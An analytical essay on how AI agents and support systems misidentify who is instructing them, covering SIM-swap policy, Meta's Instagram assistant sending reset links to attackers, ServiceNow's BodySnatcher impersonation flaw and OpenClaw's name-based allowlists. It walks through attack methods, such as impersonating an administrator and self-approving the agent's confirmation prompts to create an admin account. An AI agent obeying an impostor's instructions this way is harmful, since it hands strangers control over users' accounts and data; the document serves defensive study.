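The staged calls had unusual influence on policy. Jessica Rosenworcel, the acting head of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), cited them when she began to draft new rules in September 2021. She said the study had found that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed, and that such fraud was growing. The first claim is a broad generalization from 39 successes in 50 staged calls, and the study didn't measure growth. Lee and colleagues note that the eventual rules cite the research more than 50 times.

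The rules that the FCC (2023) published in December require carriers to use secure methods to authenticate a customer before redirecting a number to a new device or provider. Carriers must also notify the customer immediately of any request for a SIM change or port-out. The order formally took effect on 8 January 2024, but the FCC delayed several sections indefinitely pending a separate review of the paperwork they would create. Carriers had until 8 July 2024 to meet the remaining requirements.

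Trade associations asked for more time to comply with all of the rules, until March 2025 or the end of the review. The FCC granted only part of the request, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024). Commsrisk (2024), a trade publication, blamed the relaxed deadlines on officials who had not finished the review. The rules' publication in 2023 therefore didn't settle when carriers had to meet each requirement, and a company that wants to depend on one should check whether that section is in force.

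EPIC, an American privacy group, had asked the FCC not to delay the order and to make carriers report incidents of fraud. Such reports would give the United States data more like the British figures.

NIST's 2016 draft guidelines deprecated codes sent by text, but a year later it softened this to "restricted", meaning that a service may use them but has to accept known risks. The 2025 edition still restricts codes sent by text or phone call. A service that uses them must offer at least one unrestricted alternative, explain the risk to its users and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, it should consider warning signs such as a recent SIM change or number port. NIST also treats changing a registered number as binding a new authenticator, so an agent following its rules couldn't simply accept "this is my new number" by text.

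### What an agent can check

Sending a fresh code doesn't detect a change of holder, because the code reaches whoever now has the number, whether a thief or a new customer. Trusting the number displayed on an incoming call or text is worse, since a caller can forge it. Lee and Narayanan mention automated phone lines, such as those for credit cards, that read out account information to any caller whose number matches a customer's file. When the number changes hands, the line gives the old holder's details to the new one until somebody corrects the file. An agent that files Alice's conversations under her phone number would do the same. According to the Princeton list, WhatsApp and Signal also used the phone number as the identifier, so whoever took over a number could receive future messages.

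Many carriers sell businesses a lookup that shows whether a number has recently moved to a different SIM. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice changes her SIM every two years, or about a 1% chance in any given week, and that 80% of SIM-swap thieves use a number within a week of taking it. If the lookup shows a change in the past week, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.8, which favours a thief over Alice by 80 to 1. If it shows no change, the ratio is 0.99/0.2, which favours Alice by about 5 to 1. The lookup is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop trusting a phone than for deciding when to trust it.

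A thief can also wait until the week is over. The agent could instead check whether the SIM has changed since Alice last confirmed the number from her laptop, so that waiting doesn't help him. Alice will have to confirm the number again whenever she replaces her SIM, which takes a minute every couple of years.

Even so, the lookup misses every attack that leaves the SIM alone. Someone may steal Alice's phone, talk her into reading out a code, or intercept her texts through weaknesses in the network that carriers use to exchange messages.

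The FCC has set up a database for reassigned numbers, to which carriers report disconnections every month. It is meant to help legitimate automated callers, such as pharmacies with prescription reminders, avoid calling strangers. Lee and Narayanan weren't sure that websites could use it to protect accounts. A SIM swap would not appear in the database, because the number was never disconnected.

The 45-day rule allows a simpler protection that needs no access to anyone's records. The agent could let its link to Alice's phone expire unless, within every 45 days, she answers a code on the phone and confirms it from her laptop. Even if she loses the number the day after confirming it, the link expires before the carrier may give the number to anyone else. This works only where such a rule exists and carriers obey it, and it doesn't protect against a SIM swap, which can take minutes.

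Carriers' notices of SIM changes could help with swaps if they reach Alice somewhere other than the phone she is about to lose. If they go to her email and the agent can read it, the agent could suspend the phone's authority as soon as one arrives. An attacker might forge a notice, but that would only cause a false split, which Alice could undo from her laptop.

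## Incidents in which AI agents took one person for another

In the spring of 2026, people got into other people's Instagram accounts because Meta's AI support assistant would send a password reset link to an address they chose. Unlike SIM swappers, they did not have to intercept a code meant for somebody else. Researchers have found related faults in the AI agents of ServiceNow, a business software company, and in OpenClaw. The faults in these two systems are known from demonstrations and reports to the developers, and there is no public evidence of attacks.

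### Meta's support assistant

Someone locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the system should have compared the address the person gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent the link anyway. A stranger could therefore receive the link for somebody else's account, choose a new password, and log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor login.

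Using a reset link proves access to the mailbox that received it. That is evidence of owning the account only if the mailbox already belonged to the account's owner. When a service sends the link to an address that the person requesting it has just supplied, an impostor can pass the test as easily as the owner, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 1. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the claim that the stranger's address "speaks for" Alice, the account's owner, comes from that address and not from Alice.

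Meta reported 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, and the AI news site The Decoder both present this total as a minimum, while SecurityWeek, a trade publication, treats it as a maximum. Meta's letter to Nebraska supports SecurityWeek's reading if the company used the same method for every state. Meta counted accounts whose password someone had reset through the tool, whose owner had no two-factor login and which an intruder had probably entered. It calls the Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets themselves. Even if the total is a maximum for accounts that met these criteria, it excludes any other takeovers.

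The reports also differ on how long the misuse lasted. Meta told Maine that the breach occurred on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. The Decoder's "nearly seven weeks" fits only if the campaign continued into June. Whittaker calls the abuse "months-long" but dates its start to around 17 April. The longer estimates may come from 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the takeovers. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that 404 Media had seen Telegram messages indicating that the flaw was several months old.

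Meta had announced the assistant only in March, but the bug could be older, since the company says it was in a separate piece of code. 17 April may also be only the earliest misuse that Meta found. The evidence best supports a little over six weeks of known misuse, but the flaw may have existed for an unknown period before that.

It is less clear when the takeovers stopped. Meta says that it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the misuse. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* and Whittaker both mention reports of attacks after Meta had announced a fix. These reports don't necessarily contradict Meta, because an intruder who had already changed a password would have kept access until Meta put the account behind a new login check, and the owner might not have noticed until then. But Meta's letter doesn't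 address the reports, so the attackers may have had a second way in.

Tangermann writes that changing the account's email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor login, whereas Meta says that two-factor login kept them out. Whittaker describes a code sent to the new address to confirm that the hackers controlled it. A likely explanation is that Tangermann mistook this code for the second factor. Meta's count excludes accounts with two-factor login by definition, so it can't show who is right.

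The hackers' description of the method also differs from Meta's. They said they had asked the assistant to change the email address on the target's account, and SecurityWeek writes that they had their own address linked to it. Meta mentions only a reset link sent to an address that was not associated with the account. Both may be describing the same event, since the hackers knew what they had typed and Meta knew how its software responded, but they differ on whether the hacker's address stayed on the account. If it did, the hacker could have requested another reset later without the bug, much as in a Trojan identifier attack, and cancelling the first link would not have ended the hacker's access. Meta doesn't say whether it found or deleted any such addresses.

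It required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to authenticate again and choose new passwords. It plans to fix the address comparison before relaunching the tool, and it is reviewing similar recovery procedures in its other products.

The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Hackers offered stolen accounts for sale. Meta says it doesn't know what personal information the hackers viewed, if any, but they could have seen private messages, birth dates and which other services were connected to each account.

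Accounts differ on who or what made the mistake. Whittaker writes that the hackers "tricked" the chatbot, and 404 Media took the case as a warning against leaving support to AI. Meta says the assistant worked as intended and blames the separate code. The software developer Simon Willison thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. Willison (2026) objected instead that Meta had given a chatbot the power to rush through the entire recovery process.

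Meta's planned repair is consistent with its explanation, though the company has an interest in defending its assistant. If the code compares the addresses correctly, it will refuse a stranger's address no matter what the model passes on. Willison's objection holds even if Meta is right about the bug, because the company had designed the process with only one check on a stranger's request for a new password, so a single bug was enough to let the stranger into the account.

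### ServiceNow and BodySnatcher

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to handle support requests and store records about staff and customers. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, lets employees order a laptop or report a fault from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. When a message arrives from outside, the platform has to check that it comes from an approved integration (the software that connects the chat service to ServiceNow). It also has to work out which employee wrote the message so that it can apply that employee's permissions.

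Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents had faulty checks on both the integration sending a message and the person it came from. He named the flaw BodySnatcher and described it in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*. Integrations authenticated with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with these connections switched on. To link the sender to an employee, the platform then required only the employee's email address. An outsider who knew an administrator's address could therefore send messages as that administrator. The company's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication did not prevent this, because the outsider never had to log in.

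The nOAuth vulnerability also came from linking by email address, but exploiting it required the attacker to log in through an identity provider, while the attacker here only had to state an address.

A different secret for each customer would have kept outsiders away, but it would not have justified the second step, treating the message as Alice's own. The secret authenticates only the integration, which passes on a message attributed to Alice. Treating the message as hers is safe if the integration has already established that she wrote it, but ServiceNow's software did not check that it had.

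Costello thought these two faults posed a fairly small risk on their own. At companies that let Virtual Agent hand conversations to a person, an impostor could message support staff under a trusted employee's name, perhaps asking them to create an account. But the replies went to an address set up in advance, so the impostor couldn't see them or hold a conversation.

The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. ServiceNow had given its customers an example agent that could create records in any database table, including those that define users and their roles. Costello found that a user with the necessary permissions could reach any active agent, although most people assumed that users could reach an agent only through a channel where a company had deployed it. In his demonstration, he impersonated an administrator, had the agent create a new user with administrator rights and then logged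 in as that user.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the conversation the impostor had started, so he could approve the changes himself. Asking whoever sent the request to confirm it can catch a model's misunderstanding of its instructions, but not an impostor. The demonstration would have failed at this point if the agent had asked the real administrator to confirm through an ordinary login.

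AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow as saying that it updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and also supplied updates to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. On 12 January 2026, it published an entry for the flaw in the public register of software flaws. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

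In that entry, ServiceNow rated the state of attacks as "proof of concept", which means that somebody has publicly demonstrated the flaw but the rater doesn't know of anyone using it in an attack. On 14 January the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, entered "none" under exploitation. Neither rating proves that nobody used the flaw before October. The platform processed an impostor's messages under the employee's identity, so a company checking its records might see only an administrator using an agent.

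AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's AI agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. It has a commercial reason to say so, but ServiceNow's own severity score is also close to the maximum. Costello thinks the new secret and the removal of one agent fix only this case, because customers can build equally powerful agents and equally lax connections themselves. He recommends requiring a second factor whenever the platform links an outside account to an employee. Choosing that option in the settings isn't enough, because the linking script must also contain code that performs the check. He also advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use.

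He rejects limiting logins to a company's single sign-on as a remedy. That limit would have made the new administrator account in his demonstration useless at first, but the agent would still have taken the impostor for an administrator, so the impostor could have told it to create another way in.

### OpenClaw's allowlists

An OpenClaw operator can set an allowlist for each chat service, which is a list of the people who may instruct an agent there. If Alice lists herself and Bob, the runtime should ignore everyone else. The allowlist's safety depends on what the runtime compares with its entries.

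Several of OpenClaw's connections to chat services could match users by display name when granting access. A Slack account that changed its display name could receive access meant for somebody else, according to *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. The US vulnerability database, NVD (2026), describes the same fault for Discord, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) does so for Matrix, an open chat network.

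There had already been a problem with Matrix in February. Independent organisations run Matrix servers, and a full user ID contains both a name and a server, like an email address. OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* (2026) records that OpenClaw could drop the server and compare only the name. If Alice's entry in the list was just "alice", anyone called alice on any other Matrix server matched it. Ellison and colleagues had warned against this mistake, insisting that a name means nothing without its name space. Display names also matched, so a stranger could match the entry without an account called alice.

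| Chat service | Entry in the public databases | What could match the list | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc | Display name, or user name without its server | 2026.2.2 |
| Slack | CVE-2026-53823 | Display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Discord | CVE-2026-53849 | Display name | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix | CVE-2026-53811 | Display name | 2026.5.7 |

The faults endangered only operators who had put names, rather than full user IDs, on their lists. OpenClaw's developers recommended using full IDs until people could update. On Slack, an impostor had to belong to the same workspace, which usually meant a colleague, while on Matrix he could come from any server that the agent accepted messages from.

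Names got onto the lists because the software accepted them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) compares the code before and after several repairs. One of OpenClaw's automatic tests for Telegram had checked that the runtime let in someone listed by username, which the developers had regarded as a feature. After the repair, the same test checked that the runtime kept such a person out.

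Unlike a display name, a Telegram username can belong to only one account at a time. But a user can give one up and somebody else can claim it, as with a phone number. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) therefore treats usernames as unsuitable for an allowlist, and OpenClaw now requires Telegram's permanent numeric IDs. The developers also supplied a tool that looks up the ID behind each username on an existing list. Without it, the fix would have locked out every legitimate user whom an operator had listed by username. But the tool finds whoever holds the username today, so if the username has changed hands since the operator listed it, the new holder will get a permanent place on the list.

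A similar cause may explain why the fault returned to Matrix after the February repair. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that the newer flaws arose mainly at start-up. The runtime might check a stable ID for each incoming message, but it had obtained that ID at start-up by searching for the name on the list. Whoever was using the name at that moment could get their own ID onto the list. From then on the runtime would reliably recognise that person, and might no longer recognise the person the operator had meant.

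IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) describes how a security engineer, Philip Garabandic, found the repeated pattern. He used an AI-driven tool, agentgg, to study OpenClaw's earlier flaws and search the rest of the code for similar ones. The tool turned past advisories into detectors, each for one kind of mistake. The allowlist detector flagged five chat services (Slack, Discord, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and Zalo), while the other detectors found nothing. On Zalo, the changeable name belonged to a group, so people in the wrong group could reach the agent.

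Suwansathit and colleagues had independently found the pattern in earlier advisories. They attributed 13 of the 35 advisories they examined on incoming messages to allowlists that accepted changeable names. The developers of each connection had worked separately, each using the documentation of one chat service, and had chosen the readable name even though the documentation also described a permanent ID. Suwansathit and colleagues believe that a single shared function for checking senders would have prevented all 13. A mistake in that function would affect every chat service, but reviewers would have to check one place instead of fifteen.

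The repairs make the runtime match IDs. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, an operator can still match names on Slack, but only by turning on a setting that the developers have marked as dangerous. OffSeq's *GHSA-7hxm-f538-3xp6*, an entry on a threat-monitoring site, confirms that the second Matrix repair came with version 2026.5.7, so an operator who uses all three services needs at least that version.

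On 15 June 2026, CISA entered "none" for misuse of the Slack flaw in MITRE's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026). IANS calls the five flaws "zero-days", a term that often suggests ongoing attacks, but it reports only what attackers could have done.

### What the model did and what the code did

| Case | Mistaken inference | Known misuse | What the agent's powers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Whoever asks for a reset link owns the account | Up to 20,225 accounts in Meta's count | A way to start password resets by conversation |
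| ServiceNow | Whoever gives an employee's email address is that employee | None reported | Control of the platform instead of one-way messages |
| OpenClaw | Whoever has a listed display name is the listed person | None reported | Use of any tool available to the agent |

As far as outsiders can tell, ordinary code made the mistaken inference each time. In *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, the language model itself inferred who was writing from a changed display name, and the agent obeyed that person. OpenClaw's allowlist made a similar mistake before the message reached the model.

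A more careful model would therefore have helped little with BodySnatcher or the allowlists. By the time the model saw the request, the software had already identified the sender as an administrator or an approved user, and administrators do ask for new accounts. The model could have refused requests that looked odd, but it would then also have refused real administrators who made them. A more careful model might have helped in Meta's case if the assistant could see the address on the account, because it could have noticed that the new address was different. Meta hasn't said whether the assistant could see it.

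These cases show that moving the identity decision into code isn't sufficient. Code applies its rule consistently, but the rules in these systems were wrong or, in Meta's case, missing in practice. The cases don't show that a language model can safely be left to check identities, since none of the three systems relied on one for that.

The ServiceNow case shows most clearly how an agent's powers add to the harm, because Costello assessed the flaw both with and without the agents. The email address was equally weak evidence of identity in both cases, but a false merge that would otherwise have let an impostor send a misleading message to support staff let him take over the platform once agents were involved. ServiceNow greatly increased the possible loss while still linking identities on almost no evidence.

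With OpenClaw, the damage depends entirely on what the installation lets the agent do, because the allowlist protects only the agent. If Alice's agent can only read her calendar, an impostor learns when she has meetings. If it can run commands on her computer, the impostor can run them too. SecureLayer7 notes that a Slack impostor's access could include the right to approve commands. The impostor could then approve the agent's requests himself, as in the ServiceNow demonstration. Requiring approval protects Alice from impostors only if the approval has to come through an identifier they don't already control.

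The AI assistant played a smaller part in Meta's incident, since a web form with the same bug would have let the same people in. Human staff make this kind of mistake too, as the phone companies' representatives did in the staged SIM swaps. Automation increases the number of requests that one faulty rule can let through before anyone intervenes. If nearly all the resets that Meta counted were hostile, intruders hijacked an average of about 460 accounts a day for 44 days.

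### Which cases become public

People learned about the Instagram takeovers partly because owners were locked out, some of the accounts were famous, and hackers posted videos of the method. A count exists because American states require companies to report certain breaches of personal data. If an impostor only asks an agent a few questions about Alice's payroll, Alice can still log in and may never notice. Such cases could be more common than takeovers, but few would appear in public records.

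Researchers find other cases by searching for them, and they search some products more than others. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. OpenClaw's code is public, and it became hugely popular within weeks, before it had an established process for handling reports. The advisories came in three waves, beginning with 73 from a coordinated audit. A closed product with the same faults may have no advisories, so OpenClaw's total can't show that it is less safe than its competitors.

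Much of the public record of such cases comes from a few researchers, so it depends on which products they chose to examine. The security company AISLE found 15 flaws in OpenClaw, about 21% of those public at the time, according to TechNadu's *15 OpenClaw Security Flaws Disclosed*. Several were further cases of mistaken identity. In one, OpenClaw's phone-call component could accept a caller with no number, or one whose number only ended in the right digits. In another, OpenClaw didn't apply the allowlist on the streaming service Twitch at all.

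Garabandic's tool looked for mistakes that OpenClaw's developers had made before, so anything it found would be a repetition. Five chat services shared the fault, which anyone can confirm in OpenClaw's code. This is solid evidence about OpenClaw, but it doesn't show how often the developers of other agents make the same mistake or how many unfamiliar mistakes the tool missed.

The public databases are also biased towards errors in code, because they list flaws in particular versions of a product, along with the version that repairs each one. An allowlist that compares the wrong field fits this format well, but a language model that an impostor can fool only some of the time doesn't, and its developer may have no repaired version to announce. This could partly explain why none of these three cases involves a model error.

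Some errors in the databases concern what a sender is allowed to do rather than who the sender is. An advisory listed by GitLab describes a Slack setting that opened an agent to direct messages from anyone. The runtime then let anyone who could message the agent give it commands reserved for authorized users. It may have identified every sender correctly, but it treated permission to message the agent as permission to give it those commands. Counts of "impersonation" in agents will vary depending on whether they include such cases.

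The databases record cases in which strangers could have got in, but almost no false splits. If Alice's agent refuses her because she has a new phone, she may complain to her IT department, but no researcher earns credit for finding the problem and no law requires a report. The repairs to OpenClaw probably caused some such refusals, since they stopped the runtime from accepting names that operators had listed on purpose. Nobody has published a count of the legitimate users who were kept out by the stricter rules.

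## What documentation and code audits show about how agents record the sender

Since the repairs to its allowlists, OpenClaw should recognise an approved sender by a permanent ID and ignore everyone else. This determines who may talk to the agent, but whether the agent can tell Alice's instructions from Bob's depends on what the runtime does with the ID after it lets a message in. OpenClaw's code is public and its documentation is unusually detailed, so outsiders can trace a message from the chat service to the tool call. However, the documentation describes how the developers intend the software to work, and a code audit applies only to the version audited.

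### One message, step by step

Suppose Alice's agent can open the company's payroll folder. She lets Bob message the agent about meetings, but he asks it on Telegram for the payroll file. Telegram has authenticated his account and delivers the message with his display name and numeric user ID, but nothing in the delivery shows who is holding his phone.

A channel adapter, the component that handles one chat service, converts the message into a standard form with the sender, the text, any attachments and details of the channel, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes. The gateway, OpenClaw's central process, takes over from there:

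| Step | What the runtime uses | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Bob's user ID, compared with the allowlist | Alice's reason for allowing him (meetings only) |
| Choice of session | By default, only that this is a direct message | The separation between his conversation and hers |
| Building the prompt | His ID and name, in a block labelled untrusted | That Telegram vouches for the ID but not for the name |
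| Tool call | Whether he is the owner, for a few tools | Everything else about him |
| Request to the file store | The agent's own credentials | Bob |

By the last step, the file store is in the same position as Tymshare's operating system. It receives a valid request from Alice's agent and cannot detect that the request originated with Bob.

### How an account gets onto the list

If the operator has chosen the pairing policy, an unknown sender gets an eight-character code in reply, and the runtime doesn't process the message until the operator approves the request. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code expires after an hour, and each of the agent's chat accounts can have at most three pending requests.

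Pairing reverses the usual way of linking accounts by code. The code goes to the new account, and someone who already has authority over the agent enters it at the command line. An impostor therefore has to get Alice to enter his code, rather than read one out to him. If Bob reads his code to her in person, she learns that he can read messages sent to that Telegram account, which is good evidence that the account is his.

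The operator can also approve requests in OpenClaw's web interface, after reviewing the sender's ID and other details. The instructions for this method don't include getting the code from the sender. If Alice clicks "Approve" because she recognises the display name, without checking the ID, and the account belongs to someone else, the runtime will store the wrong account's permanent ID.

Approval lets the account send the agent direct messages. It doesn't admit the account to groups, and the stored record contains a channel and an ID but doesn't name a person. But if the installation has no owner yet, approving someone at the command line also makes that sender the owner, who can change the configuration and approve commands. Alice could set up the agent and approve Bob before registering her own account, which would give him the highest authority over it. The web interface avoids this by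 offering ownership as a separate choice. Once there is an owner, later approvals never add another.

Anthropic uses a similar procedure to connect its coding agent, Claude Code, to Telegram. The user messages a bot, receives a code and types it into the running program, then restricts access to approved accounts. Here the same person normally sends the message and types the code, so the code links the Telegram account to whoever is at the keyboard.

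### The table that says two accounts are one person

After admitting a message, the gateway chooses a session for it. OpenClaw's default is a shared session, but the recommended setting keeps a separate session for each combination of channel and sender. A third setting separates sessions by sender across channels, and a fourth also takes into account which of the agent's own accounts received the message.

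The operator can then reunite one person's conversations by editing `identityLinks`, the configuration table that groups a Telegram ID and a Discord ID under the name "alice". The setup doesn't involve sending a code to either account or asking its holder to confirm the link. According to the guide to the channel docking feature, since removed, the feature's commands used these entries "to prove that the source sender and target peer are the same person", so OpenClaw treated the table as evidence. An entry can prove only that someone with access to the configuration believed the link was real or wanted the runtime to behave as if it were.

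The table affects which conversation a message joins. Under the default setting, it doesn't change how direct messages are shared, because everyone is already in the same session. With separate sessions, it lets Alice start a task on Telegram and continue it on Discord. It doesn't add her Discord account to the Discord allowlist or make that account an owner. The operator records those permissions elsewhere, and can use a separate kind of list, called an access group, to give a set of senders access on several channels at once. An access group may contain Alice's Telegram ID and Bob's WhatsApp number, since its members need to be trusted but don't have to be the same person.

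An installation can therefore hold the same identifier in several places: a list of approved senders, a list of owners, an access group and the linking table. This separation is sensible because recognising Alice on Discord shouldn't automatically give the Discord account all her permissions. But it also makes mistakes harder to undo. When Bob gives up his phone number, Alice has to remove it from every list that contains it. If she misses one, the number's next holder may get the access Bob had.

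A shared session does not prove that a sender is authorized. Suppose Alice enters a stranger's Discord ID beside her own Telegram ID, and the stranger is also on the Discord allowlist. The gateway puts him in her conversation. If the agent has just asked her whether to send a contract, he can answer "yes". The runtime may still refuse him the owner's special commands, because it checks those against the ID on the current message. For everything else, the model receives one conversation in which his "yes" follows the agent's question. This is why the developers insist that a session key only routes messages.

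### What reaches the model

The gateway next builds the prompt. *Research* (nazim, 2026), a set of notes that a developer wrote in February for another agent project, traces this step through OpenClaw's code. The system prompt, which models generally give more weight than a user's message, contained conversation details that the model should treat as authoritative, such as the chat service and the chat ID. The sender's ID and name came separately, in a block at the start of the user's message that the runtime labelled "untrusted metadata". The system prompt also listed the IDs of authorized senders, with a warning not to assume that they were the owner.

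The developers had added that warning after the earlier label caused confusion. A change recorded in OpenClaw's *Agents* renamed the allowlisted senders in the prompt to avoid implying that they owned the agent. Until then, a model that read the prompt literally could have treated Bob as Alice, even though the runtime distinguished them.

The developers moved the sender's ID out of the trusted details for speed and cost, according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): restore prompt cache stability by moving per-turn ids to user context*. Model providers can reuse their processing of a prompt's opening if it hasn't changed since the last message, and an ID that varies between senders prevents this. By April the developers had moved the chat ID too. A comment in the code, in OpenClaw (2026), gives the same caching reason and adds a security rule that text an attacker can control, such as a sender's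 name, must stay out of the system prompt.

That rule is sound for names, but Telegram users can't choose their numeric IDs. The runtime labels both the ID and the name "untrusted", although the ID is the most reliable fact the model has about the sender and the name is one of the least reliable. The model should doubt both if it follows the label, but may accept a display name copied from Alice if it doesn't.

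The sender can also type text that looks like one of these blocks. The February prompt warned the model never to treat a user's text as metadata. In newer sessions the runtime also escapes text that imitates its internal markers, but OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes this as hardening, not as an authorization boundary.

### An audit of four runtimes

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, compared OpenClaw with three related runtimes. They took one fixed version of each, as it stood on 29 April, and traced the code that builds the prompt. They looked for a stable identifier that singles out one principal across sessions, such as an account's email address, a verified channel handle or an internal user number. A display name or the ID of a conversation didn't count. They also looked for a list of what the user may do. Their findings were:

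| Runtime | Keeps a stable user ID | What the model sees | Checks on the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No | Message text only | Owner-only tools |
| NemoClaw | No | Message text only | OpenClaw's, plus a list of permitted chats |
| SecLawAI | No | Chat ID and first name | None found |
| IronClaw | Yes | Message text only | Separation of users' data, and ownership |

NemoClaw is the chip company Nvidia's package for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It adds a filter for incoming chats but uses OpenClaw's prompt unchanged. SecLawAI puts the Telegram chat ID and the sender's first name in front of each message. Anyone can change their first name on Telegram, and many people have the same one. The chat ID is better evidence of who the sender is than the audit's definition suggests, at least in private chats. In the direct Telegram chat that nazim recorded, the chat and the sender had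 the same number, so the chat ID identified the sender's account, which it would not do in a group.

IronClaw records both a user ID and the chat service's own sender ID when a message arrives, and uses the user ID to keep each person's data separate. The component that passes messages to the model then copies the text and some details of tool calls but leaves out both IDs. This is less serious than never recording them, because IronClaw's own code can still keep Bob out of data stored under Alice's ID even though the model receives neither ID. Siu and colleagues think a small change would pass the ID on to the model.

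The audit's "message text only" entry for OpenClaw conflicts with other evidence. According to a comment in OpenClaw's published package, the runtime adds details of the conversation and the sender to the user's message so that the model can read them. A copy of the April code, dated eleven days before the audit's version, has the same design. A Telegram user ID also seems to meet the audit's definition of a stable identifier, and the pairing records store such IDs. The audit cites a file that runs the model, but another file adds the sender's details, so the auditors may have missed that step. Or they may have counted the added block as part of the message text. In either case, the entry is misleading for OpenClaw, and for NemoClaw if it inherits the same prompt.

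More importantly, Siu and colleagues found no list of the user's permissions in any of the four prompts, and no check that compared a tool call with what that user may do or with the source of the text that prompted it. OpenClaw did check whether the sender was the owner, but it used the result only to withhold certain tools and didn't pass it to the model. Identifying the sender as Telegram user 1047 wouldn't help a model decide whether to share the payroll file unless the model was also given that user's permissions.

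Before version 2026.4.22, a program on the same machine could pass OpenClaw's ownership test by presenting itself as the owner, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44118*.

### Who is supposed to decide about Bob?

Siu and colleagues conclude that these runtimes leave almost every authorization decision to the model, and in their tests even models with full information often decided wrongly. OpenClaw's developers, by contrast, instruct the model in their current prompt to treat a requested action as authorized if a tool for it is available. They tell it not to refuse in advance or ask for extra permission, because the runtime's tool policy, approvals and sandbox will block any action that shouldn't go ahead.

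Taken together, the two descriptions imply that Bob's request can succeed even if he isn't allowed to see the payroll. The allowlist admits him. If reading files isn't reserved for the owner, the runtime makes the tool available to him, and the model's prompt treats a tool's availability as sufficient permission to use it. Neither the runtime nor the model checks whether Bob may see the payroll, because each is set up as if the other, or the operator, had already done so. An operator can prevent this by removing the tool or the folder, but then Alice can't use them through that agent either.

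The developers don't regard this as a defect, because they assume that everyone who can use an agent trusts everyone else. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, which may contain a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. The developers earlier described the model more narrowly, as a personal assistant for a single user. Within the boundary, anyone who can change the gateway's configuration, including `identityLinks`, counts as a trusted operator. For people with different levels of trust, the developers recommend separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

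This rule is clear and defensible, and Alice could follow it by running one agent for the office and another for payroll. However, it may not match how people use the software. Alice trusts her colleague Bob in the ordinary sense, but she hasn't given him access to everyone's salary. "Mutually trusting" has to mean that each person may do everything the agent can do, which is true of few offices.

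The assumption also affects which faults appear in vulnerability databases. The developers close reports that a shared gateway lacks authorization for each user if the report treats the session key as a security check, and they closed an issue about the missing sender information as "not planned", so such cases won't appear there. The databases do include faults that let a stranger past the allowlist. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53860* (2026), rated low in severity, describes one in which participants in a conversation could match the list through details of the conversation instead of their own IDs.

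### Recording who did what in a team

OpenClaw has since added a mode for teams that records more about who is involved. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes three roles in each session. The creator is the person or agent that started it, and this record never changes. The assigned owner is whoever is responsible for the session now, which is a narrower sense of "owner" than the principal with the highest authority over the agent. Participants are those who have sent input. Reassigning a session to Bob doesn't give him the creator's right to publish or archive it.

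People who sign in to the gateway have profiles. The runtime treats a profile, an agent and a chat sender as distinct even if their IDs match. When a chat service doesn't supply enough information to identify a sender, the runtime records an unresolved observation instead of guessing a profile from the ID. It also leaves old messages without a profile if they lack the necessary evidence. Some of these messages did come from the person with the profile, but the developers chose to accept false splits in the history to avoid false merges.

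Merging two profiles by mistake could give someone too much access to a session, because if both profiles had access, the surviving one gets the higher of the two levels. The gateway keeps the original profile IDs in its membership records, which should at least help an administrator work out who had what access before the merge.

The mode also guards against a problem like pre-hijacking. If Alice mentions a new colleague in a session before he has joined, the gateway creates a placeholder profile named after his email address. Nobody can sign in as the placeholder, and the gateway refuses to attach an email address, chat account or other profile to it until Alice approves the colleague's request to join. This prevents an attacker from attaching his own login to the profile beforehand.

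In a dispute, the records may not show who gave an instruction. If Bob writes while the agent is working on Alice's request, the runtime can merge his words into her turn. The participant list then shows that both contributed, but not who wrote what. If the agent misdirects a payment after such a turn, no one can tell from the record whose instruction the agent was following.

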